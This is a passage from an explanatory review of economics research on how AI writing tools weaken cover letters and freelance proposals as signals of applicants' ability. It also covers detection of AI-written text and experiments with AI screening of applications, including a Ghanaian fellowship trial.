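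The model then infers ability from the time spent writing. If one more minute would raise the same worker's chance of being hired by one percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents, or 1% of the $50 profit. A worker who stops there must find another minute of writing not worth the trouble for 50 cents. Another worker who faces the same rewards and keeps going must find writing easier, so the model counts that worker as more able.

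Once every worker has an estimated ability, the researchers can work out what an employer could reasonably have concluded about ability from each tailoring score. The employers' choices then show that they valued a one-standard-deviation increase in ability itself at $52.

Tailoring accounted for about 30% of the variation in workers' estimated ability (the square of their 0.55 correlation). Reputation, country and speed of response together accounted for about 3%. An employer who could no longer learn from proposals would have had very little other evidence of this kind of ability.

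This part of the study is open to some doubt because the model estimates ability from the minutes people spent, and the tailoring score also depends on those minutes. Part of the 0.55 is therefore built in. A worker who was patient or had time to spare could be mistaken for an able one. The researchers adjust for workers who get more done in a given time, but they can't see why anyone chose to spend longer. The best evidence that the estimate is meaningful comes from the ratings, which weren't used to produce it. Among hired workers, those with estimated ability one standard deviation higher were about 6.6 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating, by a calculation from the published coefficients. The estimate therefore measures something employers want, though it may not be ability.

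The correlation between workers' ability and cost is 0.19, so abler workers tend to need slightly more money to take a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives. When employers can't see ability, price matters more in their choice, and the workers who can afford to bid low are, on average, a little less able. If the correlation had been negative, employers who chose low bids would still have tended to get good workers, and losing proposals as a signal would have done much less harm.

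### The market without proposals

In the simulation, anyone can write a perfectly tailored proposal without effort, so proposals carry no information about a worker's ability. Workers compete on price, and employers guess ability from visible traits alone. As a result, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

The effects vary with price. Able workers with the highest costs lose the most, getting 24% fewer jobs, because their proposals had persuaded employers to pay their prices. Able workers with the lowest costs get 15% fewer jobs. The least able workers with the highest costs gain the most, 39%, although employers still seldom hire them.

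These shifts are far smaller than in the invented example of 100 letter writers, where able applicants lost 80% of the posts. Proposals on Freelancer.com were never a perfect guide to ability, and employers also cared about price and reputation, so able workers had a smaller advantage to lose.

The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103, and employers fill 1.5% fewer jobs. Workers lose 4% of their surplus, which is what they earn beyond their costs, and would lose more if they still had to spend time writing proposals. Employers' surplus rises by less than 1%, because lower prices slightly more than offset hiring weaker workers. Total surplus falls by 1%.

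These figures also give a rough idea of how much worse the typical hire becomes. If employers are about as well off as before when they pay $5 less, the ability they have lost must be worth about $5 to them, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. The average employer would hardly notice this change, but it matters a great deal to the able workers who go without jobs.

### The launch of the AI writing tool

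Cui, Dias and Ye study the effects of the AI Bid Writer, a tool the site introduced on 19 April 2023. Their data cover eight months of jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. They measure tailoring more simply, by how many words a proposal shares with the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. About 17% of all proposals were written with the tool, and 62% of the workers who had access to it tried it.

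The launch came without warning, and only workers on plans costing at least $8.95 a month got the tool. The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change among workers who didn't gain access from the change among workers who did. This accounts for other changes that spring that affected both groups equally, and for existing differences between the kinds of people who buy each plan. The estimate is right if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

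OpenAI's release of GPT-4 five weeks earlier was one threat to that assumption, because workers who pay for a better plan may also have been quicker to pay for GPT-4. The researchers therefore let GPT-4 affect the two groups differently, using the weeks between the two releases as the baseline. This cut the estimated gain in callbacks by about half, from 0.78 to 0.38 percentage points.

The remaining gain is 5.2% more callbacks (on this site, private messages from the employer) for workers with access to the tool, averaged over users and non-users. The implied gain for workers who used it is about 44%. Cui, Dias and Ye call this evidence suggestive because the gain disappears if the two groups' callback rates were already drifting apart even modestly. They are much more confident that the tool changed the writing. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and the workers who had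 written the most generic proposals improved the most.

The results for the market as a whole are stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The change came within the first month. The number of applications didn't jump at the launch, so congestion is a poor explanation for the change.

Workers who wrote their own proposals lost out too. The reward for tailoring, measured in callbacks, fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers seem to have recognised some of the AI's work, but they couldn't be sure, so they discounted everybody's. (Some of the remaining proposals may have come from ChatGPT, which the site can't observe.)

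Employers also adjusted faster than Spence's account of learning from disappointing hires would suggest. Those who had hired on the site before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, but even newcomers, who had no disappointing hires there to learn from, cut it by 29%. The newcomers may have heard about ChatGPT, or found it odd to receive so many polished proposals at once.

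Employers turned instead to the record of past work. They gave 22% more weight to a worker's reputation score when choosing whom to message, though the weight didn't change when they chose whom to hire. An earlier draft of the same paper put the increase at 5%, so its existence is better established than its size. Galdin and Silbert find the same shift over a longer period, in which the value of a better reputation rose from $28 to $46.

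All of these are changes in averages. Before the launch, tailoring explained about 0.03% of the variation in callbacks beyond what price, reputation and other factors explained, and afterwards it explained 0.01%. Such figures are bound to be low because rare yes-or-no events are hard to predict, but even before AI, whether a particular worker heard back depended mostly on things other than tailoring.

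### Why everyone uses a tool that devalues the signal

A small model in *Signaling in the Age of AI* explains how a tool can bring its users more callbacks while making proposals less useful to everyone. Suppose that a proposal's quality is the worker's ability plus luck, that the two vary equally, and that an average proposal scores 0. An employer who reads a proposal of quality 0.5 should attribute half of that to luck and estimate the worker's ability at 0.25.

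Now suppose half the workers get a tool that adds 1 to the quality of whatever they write, and employers can't tell who has it. A worker with the tool who would have sent a proposal of quality 0.5 can send one of 1.5. An employer who reads it calculates a 62% chance that AI helped, subtracts 0.62, halves the rest to allow for luck, and guesses 0.44. If the worker sends the 0.5 version instead, the employer calculates a 50% chance that AI helped, subtracts 0.5, and guesses 0.

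| What the worker does | Quality of the proposal | Employer's guess at ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writes alone, before the tool exists | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Uses the tool, when half of workers have it | 1.5 | 0.44 |
| Writes alone, when half of workers have it | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| Uses the tool, when everyone does | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Writes alone, when everyone else uses it | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The AI writing tool helps freelancers who use it and hurts those who don't, so everyone has a reason to adopt it. Once everyone has, employers discount every proposal by a full point, which cancels the users' gain, but anyone who stopped using the tool would look worse than average.

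A difference-in-differences study measures the gap between the second and third rows, which is the advantage of having the tool while others lack it. We can't use that gap to predict what would happen if the site gave everyone the tool.

In this simple version, the tool adds the same amount to every proposal, so proposals become fully informative again once everyone uses it. But in an earlier draft of the study, the best writers gained only half as much tailoring from the real tool as the weakest did, which shrank the differences between workers. Information lost in that way doesn't come back when everyone has the tool.

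Workers could try to stand out by improving the AI's draft, but few did. More than three-quarters of AI-written proposals went out within a minute of the click. Workers who wrote better proposals before the launch spent longer editing, and the same worker was more likely to win a job after editing for longer. An extra 3.2 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of winning, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Editing may not be the cause, because people probably take more trouble over jobs that suit them. Galdin and Silbert found that AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower on tailoring, so a closer match to the job post probably doesn't explain why the edited ones did better.

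### Do the actual results bear out the simulation?

The 19% and 14% figures come from a simulation that uses only data from before ChatGPT. Nobody has measured the ability of the workers employers hired afterwards. This method can't do it, because it relies on the time people spend on proposals to infer their ability, and that time no longer reflects ability in the same way once AI writes the proposals.

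The simulation also removes all the information from proposals, whereas the real market had lost only part of it. In 2024, employers still valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at $15, down from $26. If the model is right, the actual shift away from able workers was probably smaller than 19% by then.

At first sight, the observed outcomes suggest little harm. Galdin and Silbert report that the share of jobs for which employers hired someone was 97% of its level before ChatGPT, and the share of jobs completed was 99% of its earlier level. Cui, Dias and Ye also find no change in hiring, completion or winning bids in the five months after the launch.

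But these measures couldn't have shown much. The simulation predicts only a 1.5% fall in hiring. It also predicts that the average hire will be about a tenth of a standard deviation less able. Since a difference of one standard deviation in ability is associated with a difference of 6.6 percentage points in five-star completion, completion should fall by less than one percentage point. Completion rates would therefore look much the same whether the simulation was exactly right or proposals had never mattered.

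Prices are a better test, because the simulation predicts that workers will compete harder on price. The lowest bidder won 16% of the jobs that employers awarded after ChatGPT, down from 24% before, but an increase in applicants would by itself lower that share. Employers considered about 12 applications per job before ChatGPT and 17 afterwards. If they had picked at random, the lowest bidder would have won about 8% of the time before and 6% afterwards. The actual share was nearly three times as high in both periods, so by this rough measure, price mattered about as much as before.

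The average winning bid fell by 4.6%, from $113 to $108, close to the 5% drop in the simulation. This is weak support for the simulation, because twice as many competitors could push bids down without any loss of information, and the average of all bids fell by almost the same percentage.

The simulation may also overstate the damage to the quality of work. It counts only the part of ability that shows in the effort put into a proposal, and it assumes that employers care as much about reputation as before. In reality they came to care more, and reputation is a good predictor of quality. Before ChatGPT, a reputation one standard deviation higher was associated with a roughly 8-percentage-point higher chance of five-star completion, compared with about 5 points for tailoring (both calculated from Galdin and Silbert's coefficients). Employers who rely less on proposals and more on past ratings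 may do just as well.

Able workers without a record can't make that switch. In the simulation, newcomers get 7% fewer jobs and workers with the best reputations get 2% more, even when employers' taste for reputation is held fixed. Newcomers also face more competition from one another, because their share of applications rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards.

Together, the two studies show convincingly that proposals lost much of their value as a signal, mainly because of AI. A careful model makes it reasonable to infer that employers hire less able people as a result, but the data from after ChatGPT neither confirm nor contradict this.

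### How far small tasks resemble ordinary jobs

The jobs in these studies typically take a few hours or days, and more than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from people who had never worked for that employer. Workers most often come from India, and employers from the United States. An employer may receive about 60 applications within minutes, according to Tuck, and choose based on a price, a few lines of text and a rating. Someone hiring a permanent employee usually has a résumé and at least one interview to judge by, so an uninformative cover letter ought to affect the final choice less.

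In other ways, ordinary employers are more exposed than Freelancer.com's clients. They seldom have anything as convenient as a public rating from every previous client, and Cui, Dias and Ye warn that first-time job seekers may have no good substitute for a letter. Freelancer.com also limits workers to 6 applications a month on a free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the AI tool, a protection from congestion that employers elsewhere lack. A poor choice also does more harm when the job lasts for years rather than a weekend.

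The finding least likely to apply to ordinary hiring is that employers end up about as well off as before. In the simulation, this happens because workers who can't show their ability lower their prices. But most ordinary employers set the salary, or at least a range, before anyone applies, so an employer that hires a less able person at the advertised salary gets a weaker worker and saves no money. Wages might eventually fall if employers came to expect weaker recruits, but until then employers would bear the loss.

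The loss of the signal seems to extend beyond Freelancer.com. *Labor market signals* (2026), which examines cover letters and interview invitations, finds that AI improved letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but made them less informative. Unlike the freelancers, these applicants got no more interviews as a result. AI had mostly improved the standard parts of the letter, which mattered less to recruiters.

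## When does AI-written text hide an applicant's ability, and when does it reveal it?

On Freelancer.com, AI weakened the link between a good proposal and good work. A writing tool could instead strengthen that link if it helped able applicants much more than others. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) works out the conditions for each outcome and reports experiments with people whose expertise the researchers already knew.

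### Who gets the bigger boost

In their model, the quality of a letter is the sum of four things:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is how much AI improves an applicant's letter, and it differs from person to person. Noise covers luck, such as writing on a good or bad day. The employer sees only the quality of the letter, knows that AI is available, and cares only about expertise. The employer learns nothing from effort, because everyone in this model has the same reason to try and so tries equally hard. Expertise shows directly in the text, whereas the freelancers in Galdin and Silbert's model reveal their ability through effort.

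The employer's average squared error in judging expertise is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

Here ρ is the correlation between expertise and letter quality, and variance measures how much something differs between people. If letters carry no information, ρ is zero and the error equals the whole variance of expertise, so the employer would do just as well by assuming every applicant is average.

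Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, expertise accounts for half of the variation in letters, so ρ² is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. Now suppose AI adds a boost that has a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to expertise. The total variance in letters rises to 2.5, of which expertise still contributes 1, so ρ² falls to 0.4 and the error rises to 0.6. A good letter is now weaker evidence of expertise, because the writer may just be good at prompting.

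The result changes if experts get more out of AI. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With a covariance of +0.5 between boost and expertise, the calculation becomes

ρ² = (1 + 0.5)² / (1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 1) = 2.25 / 3.5 = 0.64

and the error falls to about 0.36, well below its level before AI.

| What AI does to letters | Variance of boost | Covariance with expertise | Average error |
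|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Improves all of them equally | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Helps some people more, regardless of expertise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Helps experts more | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.36 |
| Helps non-experts more | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.83 |

The average boost doesn't matter, because an employer who knows about AI expects better letters. A slightly larger boost for experts isn't enough to make letters more informative, either. In this example, the covariance has to exceed about 0.21 before the benefit outweighs the extra variation. In theory, an extremely negative covariance would also help, because employers could look for experts among the worst letters. But the boost would have to vary more than twice as much as expertise, and Cowgill and colleagues think this case is unlikely.

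Similarity between letters is a poor guide to how much information they have lost, though people often complain that AI makes all writing alike. When AI's boost to a letter is unrelated to the applicant's expertise, letters become more varied (their variance rises from 2 to 2.5) but less informative. Tailoring scores on Freelancer.com also spread out, while employers valued each point less.

Better scoring can't fully solve the problem. Qian and Yu prove that as the variation in applicants' skill at polishing their materials grows, the benefit an employer can get from those materials shrinks towards zero under any screening rule, even a complicated one. In the example above, increasing the variance of an unrelated boost from 0.5 to 8 raises the error from 0.60 to 0.90.

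### Can evaluators spot an expert?

The experiments ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For the hiring half, the researchers asked people who had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both, to apply for a job in each. For the other half, entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education pitched a start-up in each. So every writer was an expert in one field but not in the other. They wrote both pitches without AI and could then rewrite them with ChatGPT.

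In all, 343 people wrote pitches, and 801 people with experience hiring or investing in the relevant field evaluated them. Each evaluator read eight pitches, knew which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer had worked in the field.

Evaluators rated the ChatGPT versions about 4% higher, though some of that may be because they were second drafts. On average, evaluators estimated that 45% of the writers were experts, with or without ChatGPT, so they seem to have attributed the extra polish to the tool.

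The main finding of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* is that access to ChatGPT reduced screening accuracy by 4–9%. The 4% figure is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty, which is greatest when they estimate a probability of 50%. The 9% figure is the rise in squared error on a logarithmic scale, which gives most weight to judgements that were nearly right. Without the logarithm, average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

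The measures differ because ChatGPT mostly made evaluators less sure. The share of cases in which they were confident and right (giving an expert a chance above 80% of being one, or a non-expert a chance below 20%) fell from 22% without ChatGPT to 19% with it. The share in which they were confident and wrong also fell slightly, from 17% to 16%.

The evaluators had little reason to be confident even without AI. Their average squared error was above 0.25, which is what they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. They gave a chance above 60% to 36% of the experts' pitches and 32% of the non-experts'. In the model, employers weigh the evidence correctly, so their uncertainty equals their average error. These evaluators were overconfident, so some of their new caution may have been an improvement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI reduces trust in applications than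 that it reduces accuracy by any particular amount.

Evaluators also wanted more information when the writer had used ChatGPT. They said they would pay about $39 for a background check or market research, compared with $37 otherwise, an increase of 6–9% depending on the calculation. In a follow-up survey, when asked what else they wanted in order to judge job candidates, they most often said an interview.

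### When AI helps the experts more

Evaluators rated experts' pitches higher than non-experts' on a five-point scale, by 0.18 points when the pitches were written without ChatGPT and 0.13 points when they were written with it. The boost from ChatGPT was therefore slightly smaller for experts, and the researchers estimate its covariance with expertise at −0.012.

This average combines opposite results for two groups. Among writers from English-speaking countries, such as the United States and South Africa, the covariance was −0.034. Among writers from other countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, it was +0.056. Because half of the pitches came from experts, the change in the gap between experts and non-experts is four times the covariance, so ChatGPT narrowed the gap by about 0.14 points in the first group and widened it by about 0.22 in the second. Evaluators' squared errors, on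 the logarithmic scale, rose by about 19% for the first group and fell by about 16% for the second.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with a career in education knows the English names of its software and methods, even if their general English is weak. That person can direct ChatGPT and notice its mistakes. A non-expert writing in a second language finds both difficult, while a native speaker without expertise can keep asking follow-up questions until the pitch sounds right. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, experts' pitches did change more than non-experts' once they could use ChatGPT.

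A demonstration by Cleo Abram, a science communicator, had a similar result. Abram and a trained artist each made art with and without DALL·E, an image generator, and 3,000 people judged the results. DALL·E improved both people's work but helped the artist more, because the artist could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history.

Before recruiting writers from around the world, the researchers expected the two groups to differ, and they designed the recruitment to test this. But the reversal is clear only for squared error on the logarithmic scale. The effect on evaluators' uncertainty did not differ significantly between the groups. ChatGPT also improved pitches from non-English-speaking countries less than it improved the others, although the model predicts a larger improvement for them.

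### Better letters without more interviews

Kian Abbas Nejad and three colleagues at Tilburg University ran an experiment closer to real hiring than the one on Prolific, where the evaluators were not hiring anyone. The Journal of Labor Economics accepted their paper, *Labor market signals*, in 2026. They recruited 137 job-seeking students who were about to graduate from two Dutch universities. Each had an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and the researchers blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company then graded each application without knowing about the experiment. Students could win up to €500, and recruiters could ask to meet the ones they liked.

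Access to ChatGPT improved letters by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters gained more (0.32 at the tenth percentile). Introductions and closings improved most. In about seven in ten conversations, users asked ChatGPT for help with the content of the motivation section, but recruiters' grades for that section did not clearly rise. ChatGPT cut spelling and grammar mistakes by more than a third, but it also used longer words and made the letters harder to read. Recruiters saw no clear overall improvement in layout and clarity.

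ChatGPT did not significantly increase the students' likelihood of an interview. The researchers' explanation is that the letter's motivation and clarity best predicted whether a recruiter wanted to interview someone. This is plausible, but the experiment was small. The estimated effect was a 28% increase in the odds of a higher interview rating, with a margin of error from a decrease of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The experiment could therefore have missed a large benefit to these students, or a harm.

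The experiment also had no independent measure of the students' ability. Weak letters improved most, but that makes letters less informative only if the differences between them used to reflect ability. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* had data on who the experts were but, unlike the experiment, had no real employers.

### Can recruiters tell who used AI?

Employers could partly protect themselves if they could recognise text written with AI. In the second experiment in *Labor market signals*, 401 recruiters on Prolific, most of them in Britain, each read five letters from a set of 12, half of which students had written with ChatGPT. The researchers told one group of recruiters that some letters involved ChatGPT and asked them to say which. This group was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and the more confident recruiters were no more accurate than the rest.

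Earlier research also mostly found that people have trouble recognizing AI-generated text. The review *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes several studies in which people did about as well as chance. Teachers of English as a second language did somewhat better, identifying AI-generated essays with 61% accuracy, or 67% after a little practice.

People who know AI writing well are much better at spotting it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that they are highly accurate without training, because they notice tone and a lack of originality as well as stock words. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert readers were right 87.6% of the time across about 9,000 examples. Recruiters who now use chatbots daily may therefore do better than those in the experiment. But cover letters are probably a hard case, since people wrote them to a formula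 long before AI, and the students had mixed their own words with ChatGPT's.

Employers can also use software to detect AI-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on about 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. The passages included résumés, according to the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth. Only one detector, Pangram, could keep false alarms to one in 200 without losing accuracy. At that rate, an employer with 250 human-written applications would wrongly flag about one person. However, Jabarian and Imas warn that it may be hard to distinguish uses of AI that an employer allows, such as correcting grammar, from those it doesn't. Loizidou, Sharma and colleagues, in *Corpus and Baselines for Distinguishing Authentic, AI-Generated, and AI-Enhanced Resumes*, assembled 420 résumés for training software to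 make that kind of distinction.

*Labor market signals* includes a model in which perfect detection of AI use would stop AI from hiding applicants' ability. In the model, AI improves weak letters more than strong ones but never changes their order, so an employer who knew which applicants had used it could work out how good each letter would have been without it. Without detection, poor matches between workers and firms reduce output by up to 0.8% when about 80% of applicants use AI, but not at all when all of them do.

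But this works only if the employer can judge the quality of a letter exactly. Suppose two letters would have been four points apart without AI and are one point apart with it. A recruiter whose judgements are often off by a point or two could usually have ranked the originals correctly but will often misrank the new ones, even knowing that both applicants used AI. The evaluators in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, but its use still made them less certain. To judge the writers' ability, they would also have needed to know how much ChatGPT had helped each one.

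The Tilburg researchers told a third group of recruiters which letters involved ChatGPT. These recruiters didn't mark those letters down, but they gave better ratings to strong letters that they knew a student had written alone, and were more willing to interview the writer. Only two letters fit that description, so the result hints that proof of unaided writing might be valuable but is too limited to estimate how valuable.

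### Would newer models change the results?

In spring 2024, the Dutch students used GPT-3.5, then the best free version of ChatGPT. The researchers already call it outdated and think their results probably understate what later models will do.

Newer models still seem to write in a heavy style. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write 5,500 letters for ten jobs. Each model's letters averaged between 6 and 21 on a readability scale where 100 is very easy. The Dutch students averaged 36 without ChatGPT and about 32 with it. Newer models didn't always get better ratings either. AI evaluators that saw only the letter rated GPT-4o-mini higher than its successor, GPT-5-mini, but those that also saw the CV rated GPT-5-mini higher.

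An applicant's choice of model can therefore give them an advantage unrelated to expertise. In the worst combination that Pagan and colleagues tested, weaker candidates used a better-rated model than stronger ones, and about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place ahead of weaker ones. Small models that people can run free on a laptop received the lowest ratings, so this advantage may depend partly on who can pay.

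Those evaluators were AI models, and people may react differently. No experiment here combines a current model, human recruiters and a reliable measure of applicants' ability, so we have to infer the effect of newer models. They could make prompting skill matter less, which would remove one source of error. But they may also write a convincing motivation section, the part that GPT-3.5 did little to improve. If AI brought every letter to the same standard, the error in the model would rise to 1, the same as if employers didn't read letters at all. This second effect seems likely to be larger, because a letter that an AI writes from a CV can't give an employer much information that isn't already in the CV.

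### Clearer writing or a weaker signal?

Good writing is evidence about the writer, but it also helps the reader understand what the writer has done. An employer may overlook a capable programmer because a muddled résumé hides five years of relevant work. Correcting the résumé would then help both the employer and the programmer.

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) contrasts two views, both of which predict that better writing leads to more hiring. In the signalling view, employers treat good writing as a sign of ability, so if a tool improves it artificially, they will hire some people they later regret hiring. The clarity view holds that better writing only makes the facts about an applicant easier to see, and so predicts no such regret.

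The three economists tested this in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, on a large online labour market. They randomly offered half of 480,948 new job seekers a tool that underlined mistakes in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site, and suggested corrections. The tool could not write a paragraph for them. About 195,000 of the job seekers completed a profile and gained the site's approval.

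Employers hired 3.1% of job seekers without the tool within a month, and the tool raised that share by 0.25 percentage points, or 8%. Among those hired, people with the tool earned 10% more per hour, although job seekers with the tool hadn't asked for higher pay. Employers' private ratings of the work averaged 8.56 out of 10 for people with the tool and 8.63 for those without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Employers were just as likely to rehire people who had the tool as those who didn't.

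To explain how this could happen, Wiles and colleagues use a model in which writing a clear résumé is no easier for able people than for others. Suppose ten of 20 applicants are able, but only two of those take the trouble to write clearly. The employer recognises these two and knows only that each of the other 18 has a 44% chance of being able. If a tool makes writing easier and six able people now write clearly, the employer recognises all six and puts the chance for the remaining 14 at 29%, so easier writing has made the résumés more informative. The model assumes that a less able person's résumé can never look like an able person's, however well written it is, and ChatGPT undermines that assumption.

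The ratings support the clarity view less strongly than they first appear to, because only about 7% of the hires in the group with the tool were extra. If employers had rated each of these extra hires a full standard deviation (2.4 points) lower than the others, the average would have fallen by only 0.18 points, a drop the results don't rule out. Wiles and colleagues put the probability that the extra hires were that much worse at less than one in ten, but the extra hires could have been moderately worse without the study detecting it.

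It is also unclear how the tool could have raised the chance of being hired by 8% when it reduced errors by only 5%. In earlier data from the same site, each additional error was associated with a 1.4% lower chance of being hired, so fixing errors could explain the whole effect only if the tool had removed about six from a typical 70-word profile. The tool also advised on tone and word choice, and the published version of *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* adds that the profiles became easier to read. The true effect could also be as small as 3%.

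### What decides which effect is larger

The model from the start of this section can include both effects if we let AI reduce noise, which Cowgill and colleagues hold constant. Suppose a tool halves the variance of noise, from 1 to 0.5, by removing mistakes that hid what people meant. The error falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If the same tool also adds a boost unrelated to ability, with a variance of 0.5, the error returns to 0.50. Applications become more informative only if the tool removes more noise than it adds.

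A tool that corrects an applicant's own sentences mostly removes confusion, whereas one that can supply the content, such as a plausible account of why someone wants to work at Philips, gives a weak applicant something to say. This difference is probably the main reason the 2021 experiment looks so much better for employers than the later evidence. *Signaling in the Age of AI*, for example, found that the link between tailoring and callbacks on Freelancer.com weakened by about half. Employers had also become more aware of AI use. In 2021 they had little reason to doubt that applicants wrote their own profiles, but the recruiters in the Dutch study believed that 61% of applicants used AI.

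What was wrong with the applications beforehand also matters. More than 80% of the job seekers in the 2021 experiment lived in countries where English is not the native language, so many may have had skills that their English obscured. The Dutch students had studied in English and made about a third as many mistakes per word, which left less for a tool to clarify. This explanation fits the gains in accuracy that *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found for writers from non-English-speaking countries. It fits less well with the 2021 experiment's finding that the tool increased hiring by about the same proportion for people from English-speaking countries (7.4%) as for everyone else (8.4%).

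The effect also depends on the job. Someone hiring a copywriter wants to know how well the applicant writes, so even a tool that only corrects mistakes could hide something important. Wiles and colleagues had too few writers among their hires to test this. Skill at using AI can also be part of the job. If an employee will use the same tools at work, the employer wants the boost as well as the expertise. In the example with an unrelated boost, the letter accounts for only 40% of the variation in expertise, but 60% of the variation in expertise and boost combined.

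## How accurately do people and AI models sort written applications?

An employer with hundreds of written applications still has to pick a shortlist, even if the applications tell employers less than they used to, and some readers may learn more from them than others. Many employers now leave part of the reading to software. Surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but that includes many kinds of tools, and features that score applicants may be much less common. Job seekers suing Workday, a large supplier of recruiting software, described their results with about 600 employers. Workday says only 112 of those employers had switched on a feature that the lawsuit challenges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class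 Action* (2026).

### What screening software predicts

Screening software relies on four main techniques, often in combination. The simplest is the knockout question, such as whether the applicant has a degree or a right to work in the country. The software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. This enforces a condition the employer chose and involves no prediction. Mistakes arise when an employer turns a preference into a requirement, or when the software treats a missing answer as a "no". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of 40 works on recruitment software, recommends recording missing answers as unknown.

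Keyword matching scores a résumé by how many of the advertisement's terms it contains. A search for "people management" will miss someone who "led a team of twelve", so newer systems convert the résumé and the advertisement into numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close those numbers are. Both methods measure how much the résumé resembles the advertisement, so an applicant who asks a chatbot to rewrite a résumé around the advertisement can raise the score without becoming any better at the job.

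Other systems learn from an employer's or a job site's records of which applicants recruiters clicked on, interviewed or hired. Their scores predict whether a recruiter would do the same with a new applicant. Zhao and Wei point out that clicks are plentiful but weak evidence, while hires are better evidence but rare and slow to arrive. A firm could train a model on job performance instead, but it has no performance records for the people it turned away.

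General AI models such as GPT-4 can grade applications without hiring records. The employer writes a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what earns each grade, and tells the model to apply it. The grade measures how well the text meets the rubric. Whether it also predicts good work depends on whether the employer chose the right criteria and the applicant's text is true.

Economists studied older kinds of software well before chatbots. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who overruled a job test more often hired people who left sooner. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, found that candidates selected by a model generally performed better. Li, Raymond and Bergman, in *Hiring as Exploration*, showed that a model trained on a firm's past decisions improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.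 A version that gave extra credit to kinds of applicants it had little data on improved both quality and diversity.

### Why agreement with recruiters is not validity

A common way to test screening software is to check how often it agrees with recruiters. But recruiters disagree with one another, often work from vague criteria, and may repeat old prejudices, so Zhao and Wei warn against treating recruiters' judgements as the correct answers.

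The arithmetic of correlation shows how little agreement proves. Let *v* be the recruiter's validity (the correlation between the recruiter's scores and later job performance) and *a* the correlation between the software's scores and the recruiter's. The software's validity must then lie in the range

*a* × *v* ± √((1 − *a*²) × (1 − *v*²))

If a recruiter's validity is 0.30 and the software's agreement with the recruiter is very high, at 0.90, the software's validity could still be anything from −0.15 to 0.69. It is highest when the software departs from the recruiter mostly where the recruiter was wrong, and lowest when it departs mostly where the recruiter was right. If the departures are unrelated to performance, the software's validity is 0.27, slightly worse than the recruiter's.

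Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. Zhao and Wei describe a study that found limited agreement between GPT-4's and recruiters' ratings of real résumés, but such a comparison can't show whose ratings were right. An employer can find that out only by letting people choose some candidates and software choose others, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups.

### An experiment with teaching fellowships

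*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports such an experiment with a non-profit in Ghana that places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions about their motivation, their idea of a good education, obstacles they have overcome and times they have led others. Graders mark each essay from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the non-profit invites anyone with at least 18 points in total to an assessment day. There, other assessors run a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Candidates who average at least 50 out of 100 receive an offer.

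In 2023, the first year in which applicants had ChatGPT, the researchers randomly divided 697 applications among three procedures. In the first, only people graded the essays. In the second, people gave a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then gave a final grade. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. GPT-4 received the rubric, some guidance on applying it and a description of the organisation, but no graded examples. Assessors at the assessment day didn't know which procedure had selected each candidate.

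| | People alone | People advised by GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Invited to the assessment day | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended it | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted it | 15% (29 people) | 16% (54 people) | 26% (46 people) |

Using GPT-4 alone raised the share of applicants hired by an estimated 10.9 percentage points, or 73%, after adjusting for differences such as who graded the essays and how long they were. The plausible range is about 2 to 19 points. Advice from GPT-4 raised the share by only 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

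### How much of the gain came from inviting more people?

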